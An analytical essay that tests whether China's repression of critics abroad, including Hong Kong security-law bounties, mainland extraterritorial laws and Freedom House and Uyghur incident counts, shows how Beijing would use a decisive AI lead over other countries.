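# China's Transnational Repression as Evidence of How It Would Use AI Dominance Abroad

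## The claim being tested and the evidence that bears on it

Transnational repression means acts by a state across its borders to silence, punish or force home its critics, exiles or diaspora. Methods include assassination, abduction, misuse of extradition requests, online harassment and coercion by proxy, in which police threaten or punish relatives at home to make a person abroad stop speaking out or return. Dozens of governments use some of these methods. China's government targets Hong Kong activists, students who criticize it and Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the western region of Xinjiang. It also presses foreign companies, universities and governments over what they say and do about China.

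Some advocates of a democratic lead in AI hold that an AI-dominant China, one so far ahead that other states could not resist its demands, would impose its terms on other countries as well as on its own people. The way Beijing already treats people and institutions outside its borders is relevant to this claim, but it bears on only one of the claim's several parts.

### The lock-in premise

The lock-in premise holds that a state with a decisive AI lead could fix its political terms in place for a very long time and, in the part that matters here, that China would do so abroad as well as at home. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

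1. China gains a lead in AI so large that other states cannot match its power.
2. AI takes over the work of police, censors, informers and soldiers, so the leadership no longer depends on people who might refuse an order.
3. The leadership wants its terms to hold in other countries too.
4. Nobody, inside China or outside it, can undo the result.

Three of these are mainly claims about technology and power. Conduct abroad can test only step 3, which concerns what China's leaders want from the rest of the world. A police visit to the parents of a student overseas may have some bearing on that, but it has none on whether software can replace the police or whether a two-year lead would be decisive.

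The other steps are contestable. China does not lead in AI now. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) put American models at least several months ahead, though it called such estimates uncertain. Even a real lead might not be decisive, although Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in 1991. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the LessWrong forum, calls the idea of such a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined".

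The step about enforcers bears on the step about wants because repression abroad is labour-intensive today. Somebody has to identify a masked protester, find their cousin in the home village and make the call. If AI does that work cheaply, China could reach far more people abroad without any change in what its leaders want. A forecast that China would do more of what it already does is therefore much easier to defend than a forecast that it would start doing something new.

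### Who states the premise, and on what evidence

Aschenbrenner's version covers all four steps. He writes that a dictator with superintelligence could "impose their will on other countries", and at home could command a robotic army and police force programmed for perfect obedience, which would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. His evidence about the character of China's rulers is a list: the continued veneration of Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, Xi Jinping's open-ended rule, threats against a free neighbour, and the pursuit of a China-centred world order. He refers to exiles once, when he mentions police stations summoning families whose child has joined a protest overseas. Most of the other examples are of repression under Chinese rule. He admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party),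 and allows that it might leave other countries alone, but he argues that nobody should bet on it. This is an argument about risk, so it could hold even if there were little evidence of how China would act abroad.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. He argues that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", and that AI would remove this limit. He adds that a country could use an advantage in AI to gain power over other countries, and that the two concerns together raise the possibility of "a global totalitarian dictatorship". The link between these concerns is weak. The first is about how a government treats its own population and the second is about what a strong state can do to weaker ones, and a government could have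 both capacities without wanting to export its system.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as singling out China because it ranks second in AI, is the country most likely to overtake the United States, and has a government that is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". These are facts about China's AI capability and how its government rules at home. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names the Chinese people as those most likely to suffer.

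Anthropic's own paper, dated 14 May 2026, repeats the point about "human enforcers" and ends its account of the threat with the sentence "A CCP-led AI frontier could dramatically strengthen repression around the world." Its evidence is censorship, surveillance in Xinjiang, the hacking of companies and governments, and exports of surveillance technology that help other autocrats stifle dissent. The paper does not discuss the pursuit of exiles. Hacking and exports do happen abroad, but they are poor evidence of a wish to govern anyone, because many capable states spy on their rivals and foreign autocrats buy surveillance systems by choice. The paper's bad scenario for 2028 is also milder than the lock-in premise. In that scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, and Beijing gains through cyber operations and through cheap data centres that give it influence over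 the countries using them.

Other versions of the claim draw more on evidence from outside China. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* relies on technology exports and on data the Party gathers abroad. *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, comes closest to the evidence at issue here because it discusses the targeting of dissidents in the United States and other democracies alongside China's preparations for a new generation of mass surveillance.

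Several people who make the argument gain from it. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on the chips they can buy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". A commercial interest does not make the claim false, but it does mean that the number of executives repeating it is no substitute for evidence.

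*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, raises a more serious objection, to the inference itself. Replying to Amodei, it argues that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country, and that the relevant question is whether the country is aggressive beyond its borders. This is correct but incomplete, and it is why transnational repression deserves a close look. In these cases, a government's treatment of its critics crosses borders and reaches people whom another state has a duty to protect.

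### Three meanings of "China wins"

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, the blogger Arjun Panickssery collects warnings by politicians and technology executives about losing the AI race and finds that they shift between different threats. These threats need separate names so that I can treat each one fairly.

*Takeover.* China overthrows and controls the American government, perhaps as part of dominating the whole world.

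*Prestige.* China becomes richer and more admired, and much of the world copies its way of governing, as many countries have copied America's.

AI dominance would make the Chinese government impossible to overthrow, whereas an America that gained dominance first could topple that government and install one closer to American values.

Panickssery thinks most of the warnings he quotes are about takeover, and he considers those warnings unfounded given China's past restraint. He reads Amodei's sentence about autocracies without human limits as a warning about entrenchment.

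China's conduct abroad can inform the takeover reading, since it concerns what Beijing does to others when it has the means. It is little help in assessing the prestige reading, because people who copy a system they admire are not being coerced, although Beijing's pressure on foreign speech may improve the image they admire. Entrenchment is harder to distinguish from takeover. A government that cares only about staying in power at home still has good reason to pursue exiles, who can organise, publish and lobby where its police cannot arrest them. One would therefore expect heavy repression abroad from a leadership that wants only to survive as well as from one bent on takeover.

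China might decide what a professor in Canada can safely publish without toppling any government, and none of the three names covers that possibility. Much of the record concerns this middle ground, so assessing it requires a finer scale.

### Five levels of control

| Level | What a state controls abroad | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own nationals, exiles and diaspora | Police summon the parents of a student who joined a protest overseas |
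| 2 | What anyone says about it | Chinese officials press foreign venues not to show the dissident artist Badiucao |
| 3 | How other governments act towards it | In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur asylum seekers back to China, though other countries had offered to take them, and acknowledged that sending them elsewhere risked Chinese retaliation |
| 4 | The internal government of other countries | Hypothetical: Beijing makes a state ban a party or rewrite its press law in return for access to Chinese AI |
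| 5 | Direct rule over them | Taiwan, if Beijing carried out its threat to take the island by force; Beijing regards it as Chinese territory already |

Real cases can fit more than one level. The Thai deportation involved pressure on a government (level 3), and its victims were exiles (level 1). Courts in Kazakhstan convicted 19 activists who had protested against abuses in Xinjiang, apparently after diplomatic pressure from Beijing. A foreign court that jails people for criticising China comes close to level 4.

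A state can stop at any level. Controlling its own exiles clearly serves a government's security at home, but dictating a distant country's tax policy or election law mostly does not. So even plentiful evidence of conduct at level 1 does not by itself show that a state would act at level 4. The "global totalitarian dictatorship" that Amodei fears sits at levels 4 and 5. If China reached only levels 1 to 3, but did so everywhere and permanently, the result would be less severe but still grave, because no one could criticise China safely and no government would shelter those who did.

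### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two ideas from probability help in judging how strong a piece of evidence is. The base rate is how common a behaviour is among comparable states, whatever their ambitions. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 autocracies want to run other countries. Nine of those 10 harass their exiles, and so do 72 of the other 90, which makes the base rate of harassment 81%. If an observer learns that one of these states harasses its exiles, the chance that it wants to run other countries rises from 10% to 9 in 81, or about 11%. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 80%, or about 1.1, so the harassment is very weak evidence of ambition, however cruel it is.

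Now suppose that five of the ten ambitious states have tried to dictate another country's election law, as have nine of the 90 others. The ratio is 50% to 10%, or 5, and the same observer's estimate rises from 10% to 5 in 14, about 36%. Rare behaviour that only an ambitious state has much reason for is much stronger evidence than many examples of common behaviour.

China's conduct therefore has to be compared with that of other states, including democracies when they do the same kind of thing. Mowshowitz, who shares Amodei's support for chip controls, remarks that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others would presumably be the United States. If great powers generally pressure smaller ones, then Chinese pressure is weak evidence of anything peculiar to China. It is still evidence that China would apply such pressure, which is all that a forecast about levels 2 and 3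 requires.

Likewise, if a state has never had the means to topple a distant government, the fact that it hasn't done so is very weak evidence that it doesn't want to.

Each kind of evidence also has a weakness. Beijing's laws show what jurisdiction it claims but reveal little about how often officials use it. Criminal trials test facts rigorously but cover only the few cases that prosecutors can bring. Incident counts leave out incidents that victims don't report. Leaked files can show the instructions behind an act, but they may be forged or unrepresentative. Surveys reach people whose experiences never come before a court, though frightened people may decline to answer and the angriest may be the most eager to respond. Official speeches give declared aims, which leaders choose with an audience in mind.

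### Who acts for China abroad

The disputed step concerns what China's leadership wants, so it matters who carried out each act and on whose orders. Four groups of organizations recur in the evidence.

The Ministry of Public Security is the national police and directs forces down to the county level. Much of the pressure on relatives comes from officers in the exile's home district. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service, which spies abroad and recruits informants, including within exile groups.

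United front bodies are part of the Communist Party's effort to win over or manage people outside the Party, including Chinese communities abroad. The Party runs this work through its own department and a network of associated organisations. Many overseas Chinese associations engage only in harmless activities such as holding banquets and helping newcomers with paperwork. Some have hosted liaison points, which are associations or offices that Chinese police forces or other authorities designate to act for them abroad. Reports in 2022 called some of these liaison points "overseas police service stations".

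Hong Kong's national security police are the newest of the four. The city's police force set up the unit after Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020.

An act by one of these bodies does not necessarily reflect the will of the top leadership. A county officer who telephones an exile's mother may be carrying out a national campaign or trying to meet a local year-end target. The leadership's will is clearer in the Hong Kong case. In July 2023 the city's police publicly offered bounties for eight prominent dissidents living abroad, under a law that Beijing had written.

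## Laws and warrants that reach abroad, from Hong Kong to the mainland

The Hong Kong warrants rest on a law that Beijing wrote for a city with its own legislature, courts and police. Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997 under the "one country, two systems" arrangement, by which the city would keep its own laws and freedoms. After months of mass protest in Hong Kong in 2019, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, drafted a national security law for the city and passed it unanimously on 30 June 2020. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, points out that Beijing held no public consultation and that residents first saw the text when it took effect at 11 p.m. that day.

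### What the 2020 law punishes, and where

The official English version, the Hong Kong Government's *The Law of the People’s Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), contains four groups of offences:

- Secession: acting to separate Hong Kong or any other part of China from the country, "whether or not by force or threat of force".
- Subversion: using force or "other unlawful means" to overthrow or undermine China's constitutional system, or to seriously disrupt the work of its state bodies.
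- Terrorist activities: violence, arson, sabotage and similar acts meant to coerce a government or intimidate the public for political ends.
- Collusion: passing state secrets to foreigners, or working with them or appealing to them to wage war on China, impose sanctions on it, seriously disrupt its policies or stir up hatred of its government by unlawful means.

Ringleaders in secession or subversion face ten years to life in prison.

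Article 37 applies the law to permanent residents of Hong Kong wherever they are. Article 38 applies it to anyone else who commits an offence "against the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region from outside the Region." Read literally, Article 38 and the collusion offence together would make it a crime for a Canadian who has never visited Hong Kong to ask her member of parliament to vote for sanctions against it. She would face three to ten years in prison, or longer in a grave case.

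Trials under the law also differ from ordinary Hong Kong trials. The chief executive, who leads the city's government, chooses which judges may hear these cases. The justice secretary can replace the jury with three judges. Beijing's security office in the city can take over a case if foreign involvement makes it too complex for Hong Kong, and mainland prosecutors and courts then handle it under mainland procedure. An exile who lobbied a foreign parliament could therefore stand trial on the mainland if caught.

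### Two readings of the Joint Declaration

Whether Beijing had the right to impose this law depends partly on the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, the treaty that settled the handover. The UK Government describes the treaty as legally binding in its *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026). It says the treaty guaranteed the city a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997, except in foreign and defence affairs, and expressly protected freedoms such as speech, assembly and the press. Britain holds that China is violating the treaty. As foreign secretary, David Cameron called the enactment of the 2020 law itself a breach, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

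Beijing and the Hong Kong authorities read the treaty differently. In *HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report* (2026), the Hong Kong Government's October reply to Britain, a spokesman described the treaty's core as China's resumption of sovereignty and denied that Britain has any "right of supervision" over the city. According to Infobae's *China acusa a Reino Unido de injerencia en Hong Kong* (2026), China's embassy in London argued that the city's legal order rests on China's constitution and the Basic Law (the Chinese statute that serves as Hong Kong's constitution), not on the Declaration.

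The two governments are partly answering different questions, because China might have broken a promise about how it would govern Hong Kong even if Britain has no power to supervise the city. Beijing has a better argument on the scope of Hong Kong's autonomy, because most states treat secession and subversion as matters for the national government. But Hong Kong police made 69 national security arrests in 2025, some of them for political slogans, peaceful protest and petitions, which are hard to see as matters of defence. Britain accepts that some autonomy remains, and Hong Kong Watch complains in *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong* that the Foreign Office still finds a high degree of it in economic, monetary and financial affairs.

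The dispute bears on the lock-in premise because it is some evidence of whether Beijing keeps its promises once the other party can no longer enforce them. But it involves only one treaty, about a place whose affairs Beijing considers internal.

### The warrants and rewards

Hong Kong's national security police have announced rewards for people living abroad in at least four rounds.

| Date | New names | Reward for each | Running total |
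|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 8 | HK$1 million (about US$128,000) | 8 |
| December 2023 | 5 | HK$1 million | 13 |
| December 2024 | 6 | HK$1 million | 19 |
| July 2025 | 15 | HK$200,000 (about US$25,500) | 34 |

The July 2025 notice named 19 people, but four of them were already on the list.

The original eight included Nathan Law, a leader of the 2014 student protests who went into exile in 2020. Law said his life had become more dangerous since the announcement, according to the BBC's *Hong Kong offers rewards for arrest of six activists abroad*. The December 2023 round added Simon Cheng, a former employee of the British consulate. On the same day, police disclosed that they had arrested four people suspected of sending money to two wanted activists through a crowdfunding platform, according to Lo, Cheung and Ma in the South China Morning Post. The Standard's *National security police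 place HK$1 million bounties on six more activists* reported that the six people named in December 2024 ranged in age from Chloe Cheung, a 19-year-old campaigner, to a 69-year-old YouTuber.

The July 2025 round shows most clearly how broadly the police read the law. In the Hong Kong Government's *Persons wanted for suspected contravention of Hong Kong National Security Law*, they accused 19 people of subversion for organising an election to a "Hong Kong Parliament" in exile, or for standing in it and taking an oath as members. A news agency report in The Week's *Hong Kong police offer rewards for tips leading to arrest* (2025) counted about 15,700 valid votes, cast online, and described the group's influence as limited. A vote of that size could hardly endanger the Chinese state, but the police treated it as an attempt to overthrow the state and cited Articles 37 and 38 as their duty to pursue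 people overseas.

According to eNCA's *Hong Kong issues bounties for 19 overseas activists on subversion charges*, many observers see the rewards as largely symbolic because the countries where these people live are unlikely to extradite political activists. The accompanying measures have more practical force. Hong Kong's Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, in force since 23 March 2024, added offences such as treason, sabotage, external interference and espionage. Under Section 89, the Secretary for Security can also declare a wanted person an absconder.

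The secretary declared 16 of the July 2025 group absconders that August, having already done so with the other three in 2024. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Specification of absconders in respect of offences endangering national security* (2025), most of the 16 lost their Hong Kong passports. Anyone who gives an absconder money, handles their assets, leases property to or from them or goes into business with them risks seven years in prison. The ban on funding includes payments to online platforms and pages the absconder has set up, so a person in Hong Kong can commit a crime by paying to support an exile's channel. A government spokesperson said officials took these steps "to make a significant impact".

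Relatives who stayed in Hong Kong come under pressure too. Andrew Firmin of Civicus, a global alliance of civil society groups, wrote for IPS Noticias that police detained Nathan Law's parents and brother for questioning, and that the authorities have begun to pursue exiles with baseless tax demands. The Standard reported that in August 2025 police summoned a relative of someone in the July 2025 group, and in November they questioned another wanted person's mother.

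In February 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced Kwok Yin-sang, the father of the wanted activist Anna Kwok, to eight months in prison. He had tried to cash in an insurance policy that served as savings for his daughter's education. Prosecutors could argue that he had handled a fugitive's assets, which the ordinance forbids. Even so, the father of an activist abroad can be imprisoned over ordinary family business because his daughter is wanted. No foreign government can prevent this, because the father, the insurer and the court are all in Hong Kong.

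### Mainland law on ethnic unity and Taiwan

China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since 1 July 2026, makes a similar claim in support of Beijing's policy towards all its minorities. Under Article 63, the state is to hold organisations and individuals outside China legally responsible, "in accordance with law", for acts aimed at China that "undermine ethnic unity and progress or create ethnic division".

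Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, notes that the new law defines no crimes, since only China's Criminal Law does that. Article 8 of the Criminal Law covers foreigners' crimes abroad against China only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and it exempts acts that are legal where they took place. An American who denounces Chinese policy in Xinjiang from New York would normally be safe under that rule. If the phrase "in accordance with law" in Article 63 keeps these limits in place, the article changes nothing. Clarke thinks it more reasonable to read the article as overriding them, because otherwise it would have no purpose. In that case, foreigners anywhere could face charges such as splitting the country, promoting extremism or stirring up ethnic hatred.

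These offences can cover ordinary behaviour. Clarke cites Xinjiang police files recording that the authorities punished a man under an extremism provision because he stressed buying products with a halal label.

Jeremy Daum, another specialist, replied to Clarke that Article 6 of the Criminal Law already treats an offence as committed in China if its effects occur there. Officials could use that rule to get around the limits in Article 8, so Article 63 may be less new than it looks. Clarke accepted the point, but on either reading Chinese law gives a foreign critic little protection.

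Deputy justice minister Hu Weilie defended the article on 24 June 2026 as lawful and consistent with international norms, and condemned Western reports that called it "long-arm jurisdiction". His statement leaves little doubt that Beijing means the article to cover foreigners abroad, but he did not say whom officials intend to prosecute. Analysts who spoke to Liang (2026) for the South China Morning Post expected it to serve mainly as a deterrent. Amnesty International's *China* (2026) warns that it could give existing transnational repression a stronger legal basis. The two views are compatible, since fear of prosecution could silence a Uyghur campaigner in Munich who hopes to see her parents again, even if no prosecutor ever opens a case against her.

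Beijing also claims criminal jurisdiction over Taiwan, although the People's Republic has never governed the island. In 2024 Beijing issued guidelines on using criminal law against supporters of Taiwan independence. In October 2025 the state news agency Xinhua announced that police in the mainland city of Chongqing were investigating Puma Shen, a member of Taiwan's legislature, for secession-related activities. Taiwanese officials said Beijing's aim was to create an illusion of jurisdiction over the island and spread fear.

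On 7 October 2026 prosecutors in Taipei issued warrants for two Hong Kong men whom they suspect of hiring a private detective agency in September 2024 to watch Shen in person. According to UA.News' *Tajwan może odebrać Hongkończykom obywatelstwo*, which relays a Taipei Times report, the agency filmed the movements of Shen and his family for more than five weeks. An unnamed Taiwanese official said the case was possibly part of a systematic campaign of transnational repression, but that is far from proof that a Chinese agency ordered the surveillance. Both suspects are now outside Taiwan, and the same official thinks Hong Kong is unlikely to hand them over.

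### What a legal text proves

Taipei's prosecutors, like Hong Kong's police, thus cannot reach their suspects. Cheng (2026), a researcher at a Taiwanese university, explains the legal rule that limits them in *China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress and Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*. International law gives states fairly wide freedom to make laws about acts abroad, a practice known as extraterritorial jurisdiction, but almost none to enforce those laws on foreign soil without the other state's consent. The usual authority is the *Lotus* judgment, an international court's 1927 ruling in a dispute between France and Turkey. To enforce its law, a state must normally wait until the person, or some of their property, comes within its territory.

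A statute such as Article 38 or Article 63 therefore shows what authority the government claims and what it permits officials to do, not what they actually do. A warrant is better evidence of conduct because it shows that a specific police force has applied that authority to a named person, but the police cannot enforce it in London or Toronto unless the government there cooperates.

Many governments have refused to hand over people wanted by China or Hong Kong. Several Western states suspended their extradition arrangements with Hong Kong after 2020. In *Liu v. Poland*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Poland could not rely on China's informal assurances about how it would treat a man it wanted extradited, given the general situation of torture and ill-treatment in Chinese detention. China's agents can also act covertly, as in the London spying case in which two men were jailed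 in June 2026, according to Euronews' *Two Chinese-British dual nationals jailed in dissident spying case* (2026). Clarke advises people who fear prosecution to stay out of China, Hong Kong, Macau and any country likely to give in to Chinese pressure.

His last piece of advice matters most for the lock-in premise. The legal claim already covers everyone on earth and is limited mainly by other governments' refusal to help. An AI-dominant China would, by definition, not have to accept such refusals, so it could enforce Articles 38 and 63 without any new law or ambition.

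Although these texts claim broad geographic reach, every offence in them concerns harm to China's territory, government, policies or ethnic unity. They support a forecast of control over exiles (level 1) and over what anyone says about China (level 2). They also touch on level 3, since the collusion offence can punish people for asking their own government to impose sanctions, but they do not cover matters such as how Canada elects its parliament.

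### How unusual the claim is

Beijing's defenders say other countries do the same. International law recognises a "protective principle", under which a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. Hong Kong's Department of Justice cites this principle to justify Article 38. A Chinese legal scholar writes in China Daily that the German Criminal Code also covers treason committed abroad.

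American law also reaches some foreigners who act entirely abroad, for instance by supporting a group that Washington lists as terrorist. The United States has sanctioned Hong Kong and mainland officials for conduct in Hong Kong. According to The Standard's *US removes nine Hong Kong and mainland officials from sanctions list*, the Treasury took nine officials off its list and left 39 people on it when the emergency order behind some of these sanctions expired in 2026. To Beijing, these sanctions must look like a foreign power punishing Chinese people for what they do in China.

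The American sanctions, however, restrict officials for their use of public power, while the Hong Kong warrants threaten private citizens with long prison terms for political activity. Cheng argues that the protective principle was meant to be narrow and that liberal democracies may restrain themselves by exempting speech that is not intended to provoke crime or violent rebellion. The laws on Hong Kong and ethnic unity contain no such exemption. The Chinese scholar's defence of Article 38 relies on its link with Article 8 of the Criminal Law, but the Hong Kong law lacks both of the limits that make Article 8 comparatively restrained.

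Hong Kong officials answer that democracies also punish political support. Their reply to London cited nearly 4,000 arrests in Britain under national security and counter-terrorism laws as of June 2026, most of them connected with demonstrators backing a banned organisation. The comparison is fair on freedom of speech but weak on reach abroad, because those arrests took place in Britain.

Russia has also stretched the principle to cover critics. Cheng notes that it has been widely criticized for an extreme expansion of protective jurisdiction in its criminal code. Many states have security laws that reach abroad, so having one is almost no evidence of ambition. A law that covers peaceful criticism by foreigners is rarer and deserves more weight, but only as evidence about level 2.

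### Hong Kong under Beijing's full power

Beijing's critics in Hong Kong, unlike those in London or Toronto, have no foreign government to protect them. Nine months after the security law took effect, Beijing rewrote the city's electoral system. Voters now directly elect 20 of the 90 members of the legislature, and a committee vets every candidate. No pro-democracy candidate stood in the 2021 or 2025 elections, and in December 2025 the Democratic Party, the city's largest pro-democracy party, voted to disband.

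Officials had promised that the security law would affect only a "handful" of criminals. By mid-2026, according to Firmin, the authorities had arrested at least 365 people and convicted 174 under the 2020 and 2024 laws. Jimmy Lai, a newspaper publisher and British citizen, received a 20-year sentence in February 2026. In August the High Court convicted the lawyer Chow Hang-tung of inciting subversion over the annual vigils she helped organise for victims of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre (Front Line Defenders, *Chow Hang-tung convicted under Hong Kong National Security Law*). In September police arrested eight people for alleged sedition after a gathering with flowers and slogans outside a metro station where police had beaten passengers in 2019. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong Silences Remembrance of Police Abuses* (2026) reports that every sedition prosecution in the city has ended in a conviction.

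Hong Kong still differs from an ordinary mainland city. Local courts sometimes rule against the government, and in March 2025 the city's highest court quashed earlier convictions of Chow and two colleagues. The legislature rejected a government bill on same-sex partnerships that September. But Beijing has removed organised political opposition and, increasingly, the small public acts that might revive it. A reasonable first guess is that it would have the same priorities if it ever had comparable power over another society.

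Yet Hong Kong is weak evidence that Beijing wants such power over other societies. China has sovereignty over the city, and Britain accepts this even while it accuses Beijing of breaking the terms of the handover. Beijing also counts Hong Kong among its non-negotiable core interests, along with Party rule, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. A purely defensive leadership would have had as much reason to crush the opposition there as an ambitious one. Hong Kong is therefore a much better guide to how Beijing would treat Taiwan, which it also claims, than to how it would treat Canada or Kenya.

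Beijing held sovereignty over Hong Kong for 23 years before it imposed the security law, and for most of that period it tolerated an opposition press, opposition parties and an annual vigil for Tiananmen. It imposed the law after the 2019 protests challenged its authority. Power over the city was not enough on its own to bring on the crackdown. A distant country whose politics posed no threat to the Party might likewise give Beijing little reason to act, though exiles campaigning from that country would still give it one.

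## Counts of incidents and comparison with other states

*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) finds that at least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's total, have tried to silence critics abroad since 2014. The report was written for Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation that keeps the most comprehensive database on the subject. The database holds 1,375 incidents for the years 2014 to 2025, including 126 new ones in 2025, and Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026) counts 107 host states. China's government accounts for 319 incidents, about twice as many as Turkey's, which ranks second. How strongly China's ranking counts as evidence depends on which incidents were included and on what the other 53 governments are like.

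### What goes into the count

Freedom House counts direct physical incidents, which are publicly documented acts such as detentions, unlawful deportations, assaults, abductions and killings. Its researchers collect these from news reports, legal documents and publications by rights groups and international organisations, and they sometimes interview people who know the case. They publish only cases that are already public, because exposure could cause an exile more trouble.

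Governments rarely admit to such acts, so coders have to judge whether a state was behind each one. The research note *Transnational repression* (2022), by Dukalskis, Furstenberg, Gorokhovskaia and colleagues, explains that they look for an established campaign against the person or their community, a political motive, or a way the state could reach the target. This standard is lower than a criminal court's. Freedom House is stricter about documentation. For its first edition, in 2021, it left out hundreds of physical cases, especially detentions and deportations, because the records were inadequate.

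The larger omission is deliberate, as Freedom House does not count individual cases of online harassment, surveillance or threats to relatives, and such tactics are hard to quantify, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026) notes. Its definition therefore excludes the Hong Kong rewards and the imprisonment of Anna Kwok's father. Freedom House thinks its total is probably "only a small fraction" of what happens. A looser measure comes from the Human Rights Measurement Initiative, a New Zealand organisation, which asked 77 experts on China and Hong Kong where Beijing and its proxies had repressed people abroad in 2025, by any means from assault to surveillance. The experts named 41 countries and territories, according to World Journal's *人權組織：中國跨境鎮壓擴及41國*, though their answers are impressions rather than documented cases.

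The proportion of incidents that go uncounted probably differs between states, which distorts comparisons. Outside researchers can find witnesses to an abduction, but almost no trace of a phone call putting pressure on an exile's parents. This probably understates China's share, since Beijing applies so much of its pressure through families. However, several well-organised groups document what happens to Uyghurs, while exiles from smaller countries may have nobody doing the same, which would overstate China's share. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

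Each incident also appears to represent one person, so a murder counts the same as a night in an airport cell, and one operation against a group can change the rankings. Freedom House's *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* ranked Uganda first among perpetrators for 2024, when Ugandan authorities had 36 activists seized at a workshop in Kenya and brought home. China ranked fifth.

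### A falling share of a rising total

| Period covered | All incidents | Governments | China's incidents | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 608 | 31 | 214 | 35% |
| 2014–2021 | 735 | 36 | 229 | 31% |
| 2014–2024 | 1,219 | 48 | 272 | 22% |
| 2014–2025 | 1,375 | 54 | 319 | 23% |

China's total rose in every edition, but until 2025 its share fell because the count for other governments grew much faster. Between the 2021 and 2024 totals, Freedom House added 484 incidents, of which only 43 (9%) were China's. China's share may have fallen because more governments took up the practice, because researchers got better at finding cases involving other governments, or because Beijing moved towards methods that Freedom House doesn't count. The share alone doesn't show which of these happened, and it doesn't show that Beijing eased off.

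A cumulative total since 2014 can only rise, so annual counts of new cases show the trend better. Freedom House's initial counts were 85 for 2021, 125 for 2023, 160 for 2024 and 126 for 2025. The count fell by about a fifth in 2025, although *'Transnational repression' worsened in 2025*, a news agency report in The Straits Times, said governments were persecuting people abroad "at a greater rate" that year.

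The small recovery in China's share is due to a single mass deportation. Of the 156 incidents added since the previous edition, 47 were China's, and 40 of those appear to come from Thailand's deportation of a group of Uyghur men in February 2025. Without that deportation, China's share of the additions would be 7 of 116, or 6%.

Freedom House's total of 1,375 incidents is 30 more than its previous total of 1,219 plus the 126 new incidents. Earlier editions show a similar surplus. The first total of 608 plus the 85 new cases of 2021 makes 693, but the next edition's total was 735. Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan listed among five most prolific perpetrators of transnational repression* gave 1,034 incidents for 2014 to 2023, and adding the 160 from 2024 makes 1,194, but Freedom House published 1,219. The most likely explanation is that researchers add older cases as they come to light, although this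 is an inference from the arithmetic. If it is right, the figure for 2025 will grow too.

### The Uyghur cases

A separate database covers only Uyghurs, one of the groups that Beijing pursues. Jardine, Lemon and Hall compiled it for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, and the Oxus Society, which studies Central Asia. *No Space Left to Run* (2021), their report, lists 1,546 cases in 28 countries between 1997 and March 2021. In 1,151 of these, the host state detained a Uyghur. In the other 395, it deported or extradited a Uyghur to China, or let Chinese agents take them.

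The study found 89 cases in nine countries from 1997 to 2007, mostly in South and Central Asia; 130 in 15 countries from 2008 to 2013; and 1,327 in 20 countries from 2014 on. The last group includes the arrest of more than 200 Uyghurs in Egypt in the summer of 2017. Many of them were students of religion, and Chinese authorities had often forced their relatives in Xinjiang to phone them and demand that they come home.

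Jardine and colleagues link the rise to the mass surveillance that began in Xinjiang in 2017, and say the campaign abroad then accelerated dramatically. Repression abroad did increase alongside repression at home, but their own totals suggest that the jump came before 2017. They count 851 cases up to the end of 2016, of which 632 were from 2014 to 2016, or about 210 a year. They count 695 cases after that, or about 165 a year.

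The total of 1,546 is also far larger than Freedom House's count for China, even though it includes only Uyghurs. The longer period explains little of the gap, because most of the cases date from 2014 or later. The level of documentation explains much more, because Jardine and colleagues had detailed information on only 300 cases and treated 1,546 as an upper estimate.

Lemon, Jardine and Hall later expanded the database to 7,108 cases in 44 states by 2021. Oxus Society's *Great Wall of Steel* breaks this down into 5,532 cases of intimidation, 1,150 detentions and 424 forced returns. The number of detentions had barely changed, and nearly all the growth came from intimidation, including thousands of cyberattacks. The number of cases of Chinese repression abroad is therefore about 300, 1,500 or 7,000, depending on the definition used.

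The targeting of Uyghurs may also explain why China leads Freedom House's ranking. *'Escalating efforts'* (2026), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reports that Uyghurs account for more than 20% of recorded incidents. If that means 20% of all 1,375, at least 275 incidents involve Uyghurs, and China would be responsible for nearly all of them. Without them, China's count would drop to around 45, close to that of Belarus. The Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that the allegations were "fabricated by a handful of countries and organizations to slander China". That is hard to reconcile with the Thai case, in which the government acknowledged the deportation.

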